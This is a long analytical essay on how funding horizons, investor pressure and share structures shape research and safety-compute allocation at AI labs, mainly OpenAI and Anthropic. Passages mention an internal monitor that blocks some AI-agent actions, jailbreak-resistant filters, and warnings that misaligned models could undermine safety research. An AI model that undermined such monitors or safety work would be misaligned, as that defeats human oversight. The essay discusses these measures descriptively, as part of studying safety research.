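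OpenAI's share of compute spending for research and development fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to estimates that Gan cites. Its spending on research compute still grew, from around $5 billion to perhaps $8 billion, because its total compute spending more than doubled.

| Company and period | Share of compute spending on research and development |
|---|---|
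| OpenAI, 2024 | About 75% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | About 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | About 95% |

The last two rows use spending figures that Epoch AI took from the stock-market documents of two Chinese developers. Z.ai has the highest research share, but this may simply reflect how few customers it had to serve, as its revenue in those six months was only $27 million.

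### Why research spending can still be short-term

Most of what a company counts as research may lead to a product within months. Gan's 73 percent also includes compute for free users and for Anthropic's own staff, which may not be research.

| Use of compute | Part of Gan's 73 percent? | Likely wait for a result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering paying customers | No | None |
| Answering free users | Yes | None, though some may pay later |
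| Staff using Claude in their own work | Yes | Days or weeks |
| Training the next model to go on sale | Yes | Months |
| Experiments to decide how to train it | Yes | Weeks or months |
| A new method of learning | Yes | Unknown, perhaps years |

The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, takes up a small part of the research compute budget. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts it at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax. The rest includes smaller trial runs, artificial training data, models that never go on sale and basic research. Trial runs and training data mostly serve the next few models, so the other 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute is not all long-term work.

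None of these companies publishes how much compute goes to projects with no expected date for a result. A large company could be one of the biggest funders of such slow research while spending a very small part of its budget on it. For example, 5 percent of the compute that Anthropic does not use to serve paying customers would be worth about $330 million over six months. The average lab in the slow, cheap group that Leonis Capital describes has raised about $210 million in total.

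Some research is also ambitious and commercial. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. OpenAI has set dates for a similar goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 goal extends well beyond one product cycle, but the intern target gave executives something to check after about a year.

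### The resource dispute at OpenAI

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The article drew on accounts from ten current and former employees and also appeared in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". Several people close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas properly. A former senior employee said that other kinds of research were allowed in theory, but that anyone doing them felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

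Giving a research project too little compute can do as much damage as giving it none. Suppose an experiment needs 1,000 chips for six months and the team gets 200. If the same experiment can run on fewer chips, it will take two and a half years. If the team trains a smaller model instead, and the method only shows its advantage in a large one, executives may take the weak result as evidence that the idea is bad.

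Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, led its work on reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before they answer. He wanted to pursue continual learning, but according to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more staff and compute, and the disagreement ended in a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Tworek left in January 2026 after seven years, saying he wanted to explore research that was hard to do at OpenAI. He later founded Core Automation.

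Two other departures had less to do with slow research. Andrea Vallone, who led work on how models should behave, joined Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. The economist Tom Cunningham left after suggesting that his team's research had become less impartial and more promotional.

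Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the article's description. He said long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment and included "hundreds of bottom-up projects". He also argued that putting research into real use gives scientists faster feedback.

Chen's claim is hard to reconcile with the outside estimate for 2025. If all research and development used about half of OpenAI's compute, foundational work could be a majority only if it made up nearly all of that research. Chen may have been using a broad definition that includes general improvements to language models, or the split may have changed by February. The employees' account also has weaknesses, since most of them were anonymous and people whose projects lost support may have known little about the whole budget. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI spends heavily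 on long-term research into language models and little on alternatives to them.

OpenAI was reportedly under pressure from investors and growing competition. It had to show investors that it could earn enough to justify a $500 billion valuation. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic was doing well in programming. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. One former employee described a race to have the best model every quarter, in which companies stick to what they know best.

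Since then OpenAI has become more commercial. It started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August it expected them to bring in $1 billion a year. Its president said in November that businesses now provided most of its revenue. Newer models and business products helped third-quarter revenue rise by nearly 50 percent from the quarter before, although the company remains far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The focus on language models may therefore have helped sales, but the sales figures don't show what the rejected projects would have found.

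### Google DeepMind and Meta's FAIR laboratory

DeepMind and FAIR belonged to companies with large profits, so neither had to persuade outside investors to keep paying for research. Both still moved closer to their parent companies' products.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and supported years of work on games, reinforcement learning and science. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone. Two of its researchers later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and assigned the combined group to build its Gemini models. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months to keep an advantage over rivals.

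The timing of the merger fits competition better than a lack of money, since Google was still very profitable in 2023. DeepMind has kept working on world models and scientific problems, which suggests that a profitable parent can protect some slower research even while competing with other AI companies. Outsiders can't tell how much, since even DeepMind's total compute is uncertain. Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other services, so Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute in late 2025 ranges from the equivalent of one million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

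Meta, then called Facebook, set up FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun to do open, long-term research. For its first decade, FAIR was largely free to choose its subjects and publish its results. FAIR researchers built the first of Meta's Llama language models, released in February 2023. That year Meta formed a separate group to turn generative AI into products. In 2025, after the fourth version of Llama disappointed many users, Meta hired heavily for a new group to build its most advanced models. That October it cut about 600 jobs across its AI division, including some at FAIR, but none in the new group. LeCun, who had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level AI, left soon afterwards.

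Meta cut researchers at FAIR a year before it reported negative free cash flow in autumn 2026. It could have afforded to keep them, so its executives had probably decided that other work mattered more. Research funded by a company's own profits does not face a deadline from outside investors, but executives can still cut it when their priorities change.

### Other reasons to concentrate on language models

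Executives may favour language models because they think them the most promising approach. People familiar with the dispute at OpenAI said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific scientific method and expected more from the existing design. If Pachocki was right, even a patient investor should have turned down the request.

Results since then have strengthened his case. In November 2026 alone, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. Few people would have predicted such results from language models five years earlier. The results also depended on more than larger models, because developers train these models with reinforcement learning to reason through hard problems. OpenAI funded Tworek's earlier work on reasoning when that,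 too, was an experiment.

An approach that gets most of the compute tends to produce most of the results, and frontier labs have received far more money than new routes to general AI. The proofs show that language models can do more than many people expected, but not how far another method would have come with the same money.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, and some might answer differently now because the survey came before the results of 2026. A company could agree with the majority and still back scaling, because it only needs its next model to be better than its last one.

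Some methods suit the available chips better than others. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, even if it isn't the best one. Older language models processed text one word at a time, which left much of a graphics chip idle. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes many words at once during training and so uses more of the chip. A method that needs a different kind of chip would be expensive to test, even for a funder that could wait decades for results.

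Long computing contracts could reinforce this advantage. A company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres has good reason to prefer methods that use them well. A long commitment, rather than a short deadline, would then narrow the range of research it pursues.

Researchers may also follow one another into popular areas, as in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than purely academic ones and were more influential. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

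This happened before ChatGPT, so the race to sell chatbots can't have started it. Comparing companies with universities doesn't isolate the effect of funding horizons, because companies also have more compute, more data and different goals. The companies' influence could also spread the pattern to academics who have no investors. A university researcher can get quick results by building on a company's free model, while someone who rejects that approach has to create the basic tools alone.

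### How to tell these causes apart

The explanations lead to different predictions about which projects lose support, and when.

| Cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Short funding horizons | Slow projects lose chips as a funding round approaches, even if they involve language models |
| Scientific judgement | Funders with secure money also choose language models, and change course if progress stops |
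| Rivalry | Teams lose chips soon after a competitor releases a better model |
| Suitable chips | Slow methods get support if they run well on existing chips, and fast ones that run badly do not |
| Imitation | Researchers with long, secure grants also crowd into language models |

The teams behind DALL-E and Sora, OpenAI's image and video models, reportedly felt short of resources because executives thought their work was less relevant to ChatGPT. Both systems were already products, so a funder who cared only about speed would have had little reason to neglect them. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen projects by how much they helped ChatGPT, not simply by how soon they would finish. The code red followed Google's release, which suggests that rivalry also influenced its choices.

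Funding horizons may still have contributed. A company that loses $10 billion a quarter can't ignore a strong competitor for long, because its next investors will compare the two. A profitable company could wait longer to respond, although Google took only five months to merge its laboratories. At OpenAI, the competition, the need for revenue and the chief scientist's doubts all favoured the same decision, so the case can't show how much each mattered.

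A company's records of compute requests would make a much better test, because they could show how much compute each team asked for, when it expected a result, how reviewers rated the idea and whether executives approved it. Researchers could then compare requests with similar costs and ratings but different waiting times, much as Budish and colleagues compared cancers with similar survival rates but different ways of measuring success. If executives refused slow requests more often, even for language models, the waiting time would probably be the reason. If they refused quick and slow requests equally often for projects other than language models, scientific judgement or a focus on the main product would be a more likely reason. Even these records would leave out projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

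## Stock markets and voting control

Stock-market investors set no final deadline, but they judge a company's results every quarter. Economists have argued for decades about whether this makes managers neglect research that pays off late.

### Why managers might boost this year's earnings

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Jeremy Stein showed that managers could sacrifice later profits for current ones even if nobody was fooled. In his model, investors use a company's reported earnings to forecast future ones. A manager can raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by postponing research, and investors can't see how much the manager has done this. The manager cares about both the current share price and the company's later earnings.

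Suppose a company would normally earn $90 million this year. The manager brings forward another $10 million and reports $100 million, which reduces next year's earnings by $13.75 million. Investors can't see the $10 million, but they know what a manager in this position would do, so they subtract that amount from the reported earnings and value the company correctly.

If the manager stops, the company reports $90 million, but investors still subtract $10 million and conclude that it really earned $80 million. If each dollar of underlying earnings adds $3 to the company's market value, that value falls by $30 million. Stopping would save the company $3.75 million. But a manager who gives the current market value a fifth of the weight and later earnings four-fifths counts the fall as $6 million and the saving as only $3 million. The manager therefore carries on, and the company loses $3.75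 million and gains nothing in return.

The bias grows when managers care more about the current price, or when investors rely more on the latest results. It disappears if investors can see what the manager is doing. An AI company could boost a quarter's sales by moving chips from experiments to serving customers. Outsiders would have trouble noticing because they can't see how the chips are divided.

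Investors can also make mistakes, and mistakes about long projects are more expensive to correct. In *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms* (1990), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny consider informed investors who buy underpriced shares with limited money and need a return for each year they tie it up. If they need 12 percent a year and the price will correct in six months, a share is worth buying if it is at least 5.5 percent underpriced. If the correction will take five years, the share has to be at least 43 percent underpriced.

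Companies with slow projects can therefore stay badly mispriced for longer. Managers of underpriced companies risk a takeover or dismissal, so they have a reason to choose projects that investors can judge soon. An informative interim result would reduce the problem, since informed investors could sell after it instead of waiting for the project to end.

### What executives say and what companies do

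John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). To meet an earnings target, 80 percent said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. For smoother earnings, 52 percent would accept a small loss of value, 24 percent a moderate loss and 2 percent a large one.

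These answers are direct evidence that managers feel the pressure Stein described. They don't show how much this pressure reduces research, since managers who would cut spending may cut advertising first, and most of the sacrifices were small.

Shai Bernstein measured research itself in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). He studied US companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, some of which later withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would mislead, because companies often list when their research has just succeeded. Bernstein therefore used the Nasdaq index's movements in the two months after each company filed to isolate the effect of listing. A fall in that period makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

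Companies that went public produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but other inventors cited the public companies' patents about 40 percent less over the next five years. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. But the public companies hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so part of their innovation moved elsewhere instead of disappearing. Citations fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so was harder to remove, which suggests that pressure on managers explains some of the decline.

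*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compared investment by listed US companies with investment by private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested about 6.8 percent of their assets a year and the listed ones 3.7 percent. Private companies also adjusted their investment 3.5 times as strongly when their sales prospects changed. The difference was concentrated in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, as Stein's model would predict.

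But this study measured spending on physical assets such as buildings and equipment, not research. In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns to measure both, and found that listed companies invested more than similar private ones, largely because they spent more on research. Together with Bernstein's results, this suggests that listing may change the kind of research a company does without reducing the amount.

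### The case that shareholders will wait

Steven Kaplan argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that critics of corporate short-termism have been wrong in their predictions. They had been warning about it since around 1980, so by the time he wrote, American companies should have been suffering from decades of neglected investment, but their profits were close to a record share of the economy. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns by backing the long projects that listed companies neglected, but their returns since the late 1990s had been fairly close to the stock market's.

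Mark Roe makes a similar case in *Missing the Target* (2022). American companies' spending on research has risen relative to the economy, and investors have given the highest valuations to technology companies whose profits lie far in the future. Investment in buildings and equipment weakened, but it also did so in countries where shareholders put less pressure on managers.

Given these arguments, a large, general shortage of long-term investment is unlikely. They are weaker evidence about any one kind of project, because total research spending can rise while companies abandon their slowest projects.

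Stock market investors can wait for distant profits. In biotech, they often buy shares in companies with no revenue and judge them by trial results instead. But the number of companies that can raise money this way can change sharply from year to year. About a hundred biotech companies went public in the United States in 2021, and only about twenty did in 2022. A long project that depends on selling shares may therefore be unable to raise money when it needs it.

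Anthropic's offering also shows that investors will pay for distant profits. In November 2026, a few weeks after reporting an operating loss, the company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, put its value at $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The Irish Times (2026), in *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, expected the company to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it lost billions. But Anthropic already had fast-growing sales, so the offering doesn't show that investors would wait as long for a new learning method with no customers.

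### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes five classes of share.

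| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
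| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust, a group of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, fills four of the board's seven seats, and the general vote fills the other three. The founders can therefore choose those three directors whatever the public shareholders want. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that new shares don't dilute the founders' 50.1 percent. The company can therefore raise more money without weakening their control.

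*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that preferred shareholders, who were earlier outside investors, elected one director. The founders' majority now decides that seat, so on paper the stock-market listing reduced outside investors' influence over the board.

The special share held by Anthropic's seven founders ends if fewer than three of them remain at the company for 90 days. If most of them can't agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could change it. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and staff together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic once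 enough founders have left.

Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors. They have to tell a board committee before they appoint anyone, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve one of the four directors the trust chooses and refer the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. The trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

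The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. It receives advance notice of certain major decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Its influence on research is therefore mostly indirect. Trustees could replace directors who neglected slow research but couldn't grant a team more chips. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trust's four current members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity.

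### Permission to wait and a duty to wait

This structure gives Anthropic's leaders strong protection from shareholders. A hostile buyer can't take over the company by buying Class A shares, and disappointed shareholders can't vote out the directors. The law also protects directors who give up some profit. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that directors of ordinary companies must focus solely on shareholders' wealth, while directors of public benefit corporations "must balance" it with other interests, as Gadinis (2026) explains in *Berkeley Law professor*.

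But that duty doesn't require them to fund slow research. A director could argue that ten years of work on the theory of agents would serve humanity, or that selling better models now would pay for more safety work. Either could be a reasonable balance of the interests. Delaware law generally accepts a balancing decision if directors are informed, have no personal interest in it and reach a result that a person of sound judgment could approve.

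Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over this balance, but members of the public can't. Anthropic acknowledged in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the legal form doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders, and it created the trust to address this weakness. But according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. A stake that size would probably cost tens of billions of dollars at November's prices.

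Sharma suggests that boards test their commitments by working out what a 90-day delay to a product would cost. Anthropic could probably afford one. Its contracts require payments of about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. By Zinner's account, it will keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares. The listing may therefore have given Anthropic more time before it needs new funding and made waiting easier, at least for now. But under its safety policy, the chief executive and another senior manager usually decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and trust have to approve the company's risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose similar dangers anyway.

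### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

In a passage quoted by Gadinis, the founders' letter in the filing says Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had suitable safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". The filing also warns that risk assessments may lead the company to delay, restrict or withhold other models. Investors who expect occasional delays have less reason to treat one as a sign of trouble, so this warning should weaken the pressure in Stein's model.

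Anthropic also warns shareholders that its models could cause catastrophic harm. It admits that its safeguards are "incomplete" and that people have got around them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Its models increasingly carry out its safety research, and the company warns that misaligned models could undermine that work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline".

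These warnings commit Anthropic to very little research. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as ruling out a slowdown in frontier development unless the whole industry takes part. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company's public benefit disclosures describe effort instead of results. Shareholders have no figure for long-term research to compare from year to year.

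Investors have much better figures for sales than for slow research. Anthropic's website for the offering lists quarterly revenue first among its financial highlights, followed by growth of more than twelve times in a year. One of the eleven chapters in its video for investors covers frontier and safety research, while three feature a drugmaker, a consultancy and an insurer. A company selling shares would naturally emphasise its sales, but investors who can measure sales and can't measure slow research are in the position Stein's model describes.

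### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, which is still privately held, turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. The foundation therefore has more formal power over the board than Anthropic's trust does.

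The foundation also has more to gain from its company's success than the trust does, since the trust's special share carries no right to profits. This could make the foundation either more or less patient. When it took its stake, the foundation also received a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which rewards very long-term growth. But several foundation directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

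OpenAI's safety rules are more specific than its duties towards research. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the first decision about releasing a model. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a foundation committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. These rules can stop a dangerous release, but they don't require OpenAI to give chips to a researcher whose idea will take a long time to develop.

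### Do controlling shareholders look further ahead?

Shares with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in those with one class have underperformed by 2.4 points.

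These returns don't show that voting control lengthens funding horizons. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes because investors are eager to buy, so these companies might have done well anyway. Three years is also a short time to judge slow research.

Studies of takeover defences, which protect managers in a similar way, offer better evidence. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian's *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (2018) compared companies whose shareholders narrowly voted to remove a defence with those whose shareholders narrowly voted to keep it. Because the votes were close, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Companies with more defences went on to innovate more. But Julian Atanassov's *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (2013) found that after US states passed laws that made takeovers harder, companies there produced fewer patents,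 and those patents received fewer citations.

Both studies suggest that competition makes protection more useful. Chemmanur and Tian found larger benefits in competitive industries and in companies that outsiders found hard to judge, while Atanassov found that competition reduced the harm from protection. Anthropic is in a competitive industry and is hard for outsiders to judge, so protection may help its research more than it would help the average company's. But in *Dual-Class Share Structure and Innovation* (2023), Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via linked founders' extra votes to more innovation, an advantage that faded within about ten years of listing.

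Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. In October 2022, the company's shares fell by about a quarter in one day as investors worried about its spending on virtual reality and AI. Two weeks later, Zuckerberg cut 11,000 jobs but kept funding virtual reality, which was losing more than $10 billion a year. A chief executive without voting control might have had to stop. Voting control lets founders fund long-term projects, but they still choose which ones to support. Meta later cut jobs at FAIR, its long-term AI laboratory, although Zuckerberg still controlled the votes.

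### Rivals, lenders and staff

Voting control can't protect a company from competitors, because customers can leave for a rival's better model no matter who elects the board. The political scientist Sarah Kreps asks in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their safeguards as competition grows, particularly from Chinese models with fewer restrictions. Competition could also lead a company to move chips from slow research to its next product, even if every director wanted to protect that research.

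Lenders and suppliers get their influence from contracts. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and three other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in the private sale. But Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts set the conditions under which Anthropic can draw on their financing, and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence research. If Anthropic ran short of money, however, it would have to meet their terms or raise money elsewhere.

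Anthropic could sell more shares without reducing the founders' votes, but the share price would still matter. Raising $50 billion takes about 600 million shares at $83 and 1.25 billion at $40. At the lower price, all existing shareholders would see their share of the profits shrink more, including the founders, who have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Anthropic's leaders therefore still have reasons to care about the current share price, which is the condition for Stein's model to apply.

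Staff paid in shares may care even more about the share price, because a fall cuts their pay. A rise can make them rich enough to leave, which may be one reason so many inventors left the companies in Bernstein's study. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes tensions already present among Anthropic's staff over its direction, between effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, and colleagues focused on the stock-market listing.

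In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The directors had the legal power to do so, and no investor could vote against them. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, at a time when many expected to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. An independent review later found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of AI safety. Even so, a trust or foundation with formal control of a company could meet the same resistance from staff whose savings depend on the share price if it tried to slow the company down for the sake of research.

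## Safety research: which work fits a short horizon

Some safety research makes products easier to sell, so it needs no protection from impatient shareholders. Other safety research could take ten years and still produce nothing a customer would buy. The table orders the main kinds by how long a usable result is likely to take. The times are rough, and each kind includes quicker and slower projects.

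| Kind of work | Likely wait for a usable result | Who gains first |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Weeks or months | The developer and its customers |
| Filters against misuse, and tests for dangerous abilities | Weeks or months | The developer, and people whom misuse would harm |
| Interpretability: working out how a model produces its answers | Months for some tools, years for a reliable account of a whole model | The developer, then any rival who reads the results |
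| Formal guarantees: proofs that a system stays within set limits | Months for a small program, many years for general AI | Operators of critical systems such as power grids |
| Theory of agents | Unknown, perhaps decades | Everyone, if it works |

### Safety work that sells products

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on long-term safety, published a way to train AI from human judgments. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. OpenAI later used the method on language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to those from GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained with the same approach.

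This safety research took five years to reach a mass product, but it had a working demonstration from the start. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives another example, reporting that some of the best ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people whose main concern was controlling future AI.

Filters are harder to sell. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a new set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round its safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but raised compute use by about 24 percent. The company pays for that extra compute on every answer, and most customers notice no benefit. The filters can still be worth the expense if they let the company release a model it would otherwise hold back.

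Monitoring also gives quick results. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes a system that checks what AI agents inside Anthropic are about to do. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A manager can track that rate weekly, although it doesn't show how many dangerous actions the system missed.

Interpretability has begun to attract investors. Goodfire, a start-up that sells tools for examining models, raised $150 million in February 2026. But researchers also face pressure to show soon that their methods are useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular way to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can label, did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. The team then moved effort to other methods. This may have saved years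 of wasted work, or the team may have judged a method that needs more time to develop by a test that had little to do with the final goal.

Some safety work gets little attention even though it would be quick. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six US universities. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' covered areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance, where models in everyday use could do serious harm. Neither group had a paper on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them.

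A company could study addiction within months because it already has its users' conversations. But the findings might hurt sales or help people who sue. Strauss and colleagues blame the shortage of published research on these incentives and on many safety researchers' greater interest in catastrophic risks. Their figures come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts and exclude anything companies study privately. Companies still have good reasons to pay for safety work that improves a product, but weaker reasons to pay for work that could embarrass them or mostly helps others, however long it takes.

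### When a supplier spends too little

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out when a company that supplies an AI model will underinvest in making it safe. In one example, several travel agencies use the same supplier's model in their chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers rather than the supplier's.

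The model has one supplier and at least two similar client firms. The supplier first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients can add their own safety training before they compete with each other for customers. More data makes accidents rarer, but each extra batch helps less than the last. A client's own data suits its needs better than the supplier's data does.

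A safer model is worth more to the clients, so the supplier can charge them more for it. But it has to share that gain with them, and so it collects too little data. Suppose the clients pay by subscription and still do some safety training themselves. As a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, the supplier then collects:

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the supplier's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and ρ measures how well its data transfers to the clients' work. If both are one half, the supplier collects a quarter of the best amount. With φ at 0.8, it collects 64 percent.

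When clients make up for a shortfall in the supplier's safety training, the chatbots are no less safe, but the safety work is more expensive. When the supplier does all the safety training, any shortfall makes the chatbots less safe. Clients generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. Competition can therefore increase some kinds of safety spending, although it also reduces the profits that pay for them.

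Tsoy considers only fairly minor errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that AI doesn't let one client drive the others out of business. These assumptions fit the quick work at the top of the table but not the theory of agents, where more data may not help and a client would see no improvement to pay for. Trout likewise expects market forces to work better against accidents involving a company's own products than against catastrophes that harm outsiders.

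### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and gave it four years to find out how to control AI much more capable than people. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use many copies of it to work on the problem.

OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured up to that date, to use over the four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company added compute. If the total doubled every year, the amount promised in 2023 would be 10 percent of it after one year and 1.25 percent after four.

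Within five months, in December 2023, the team published an experiment in which a weak model trained a much stronger one, as people might one day have to train AI more capable than themselves. With some adjustments to the method, GPT-4 trained by a model at about GPT-2's level performed close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks. The experiment was only an analogy for the real problem, but managers could use it to judge progress.

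In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into the four-year plan. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

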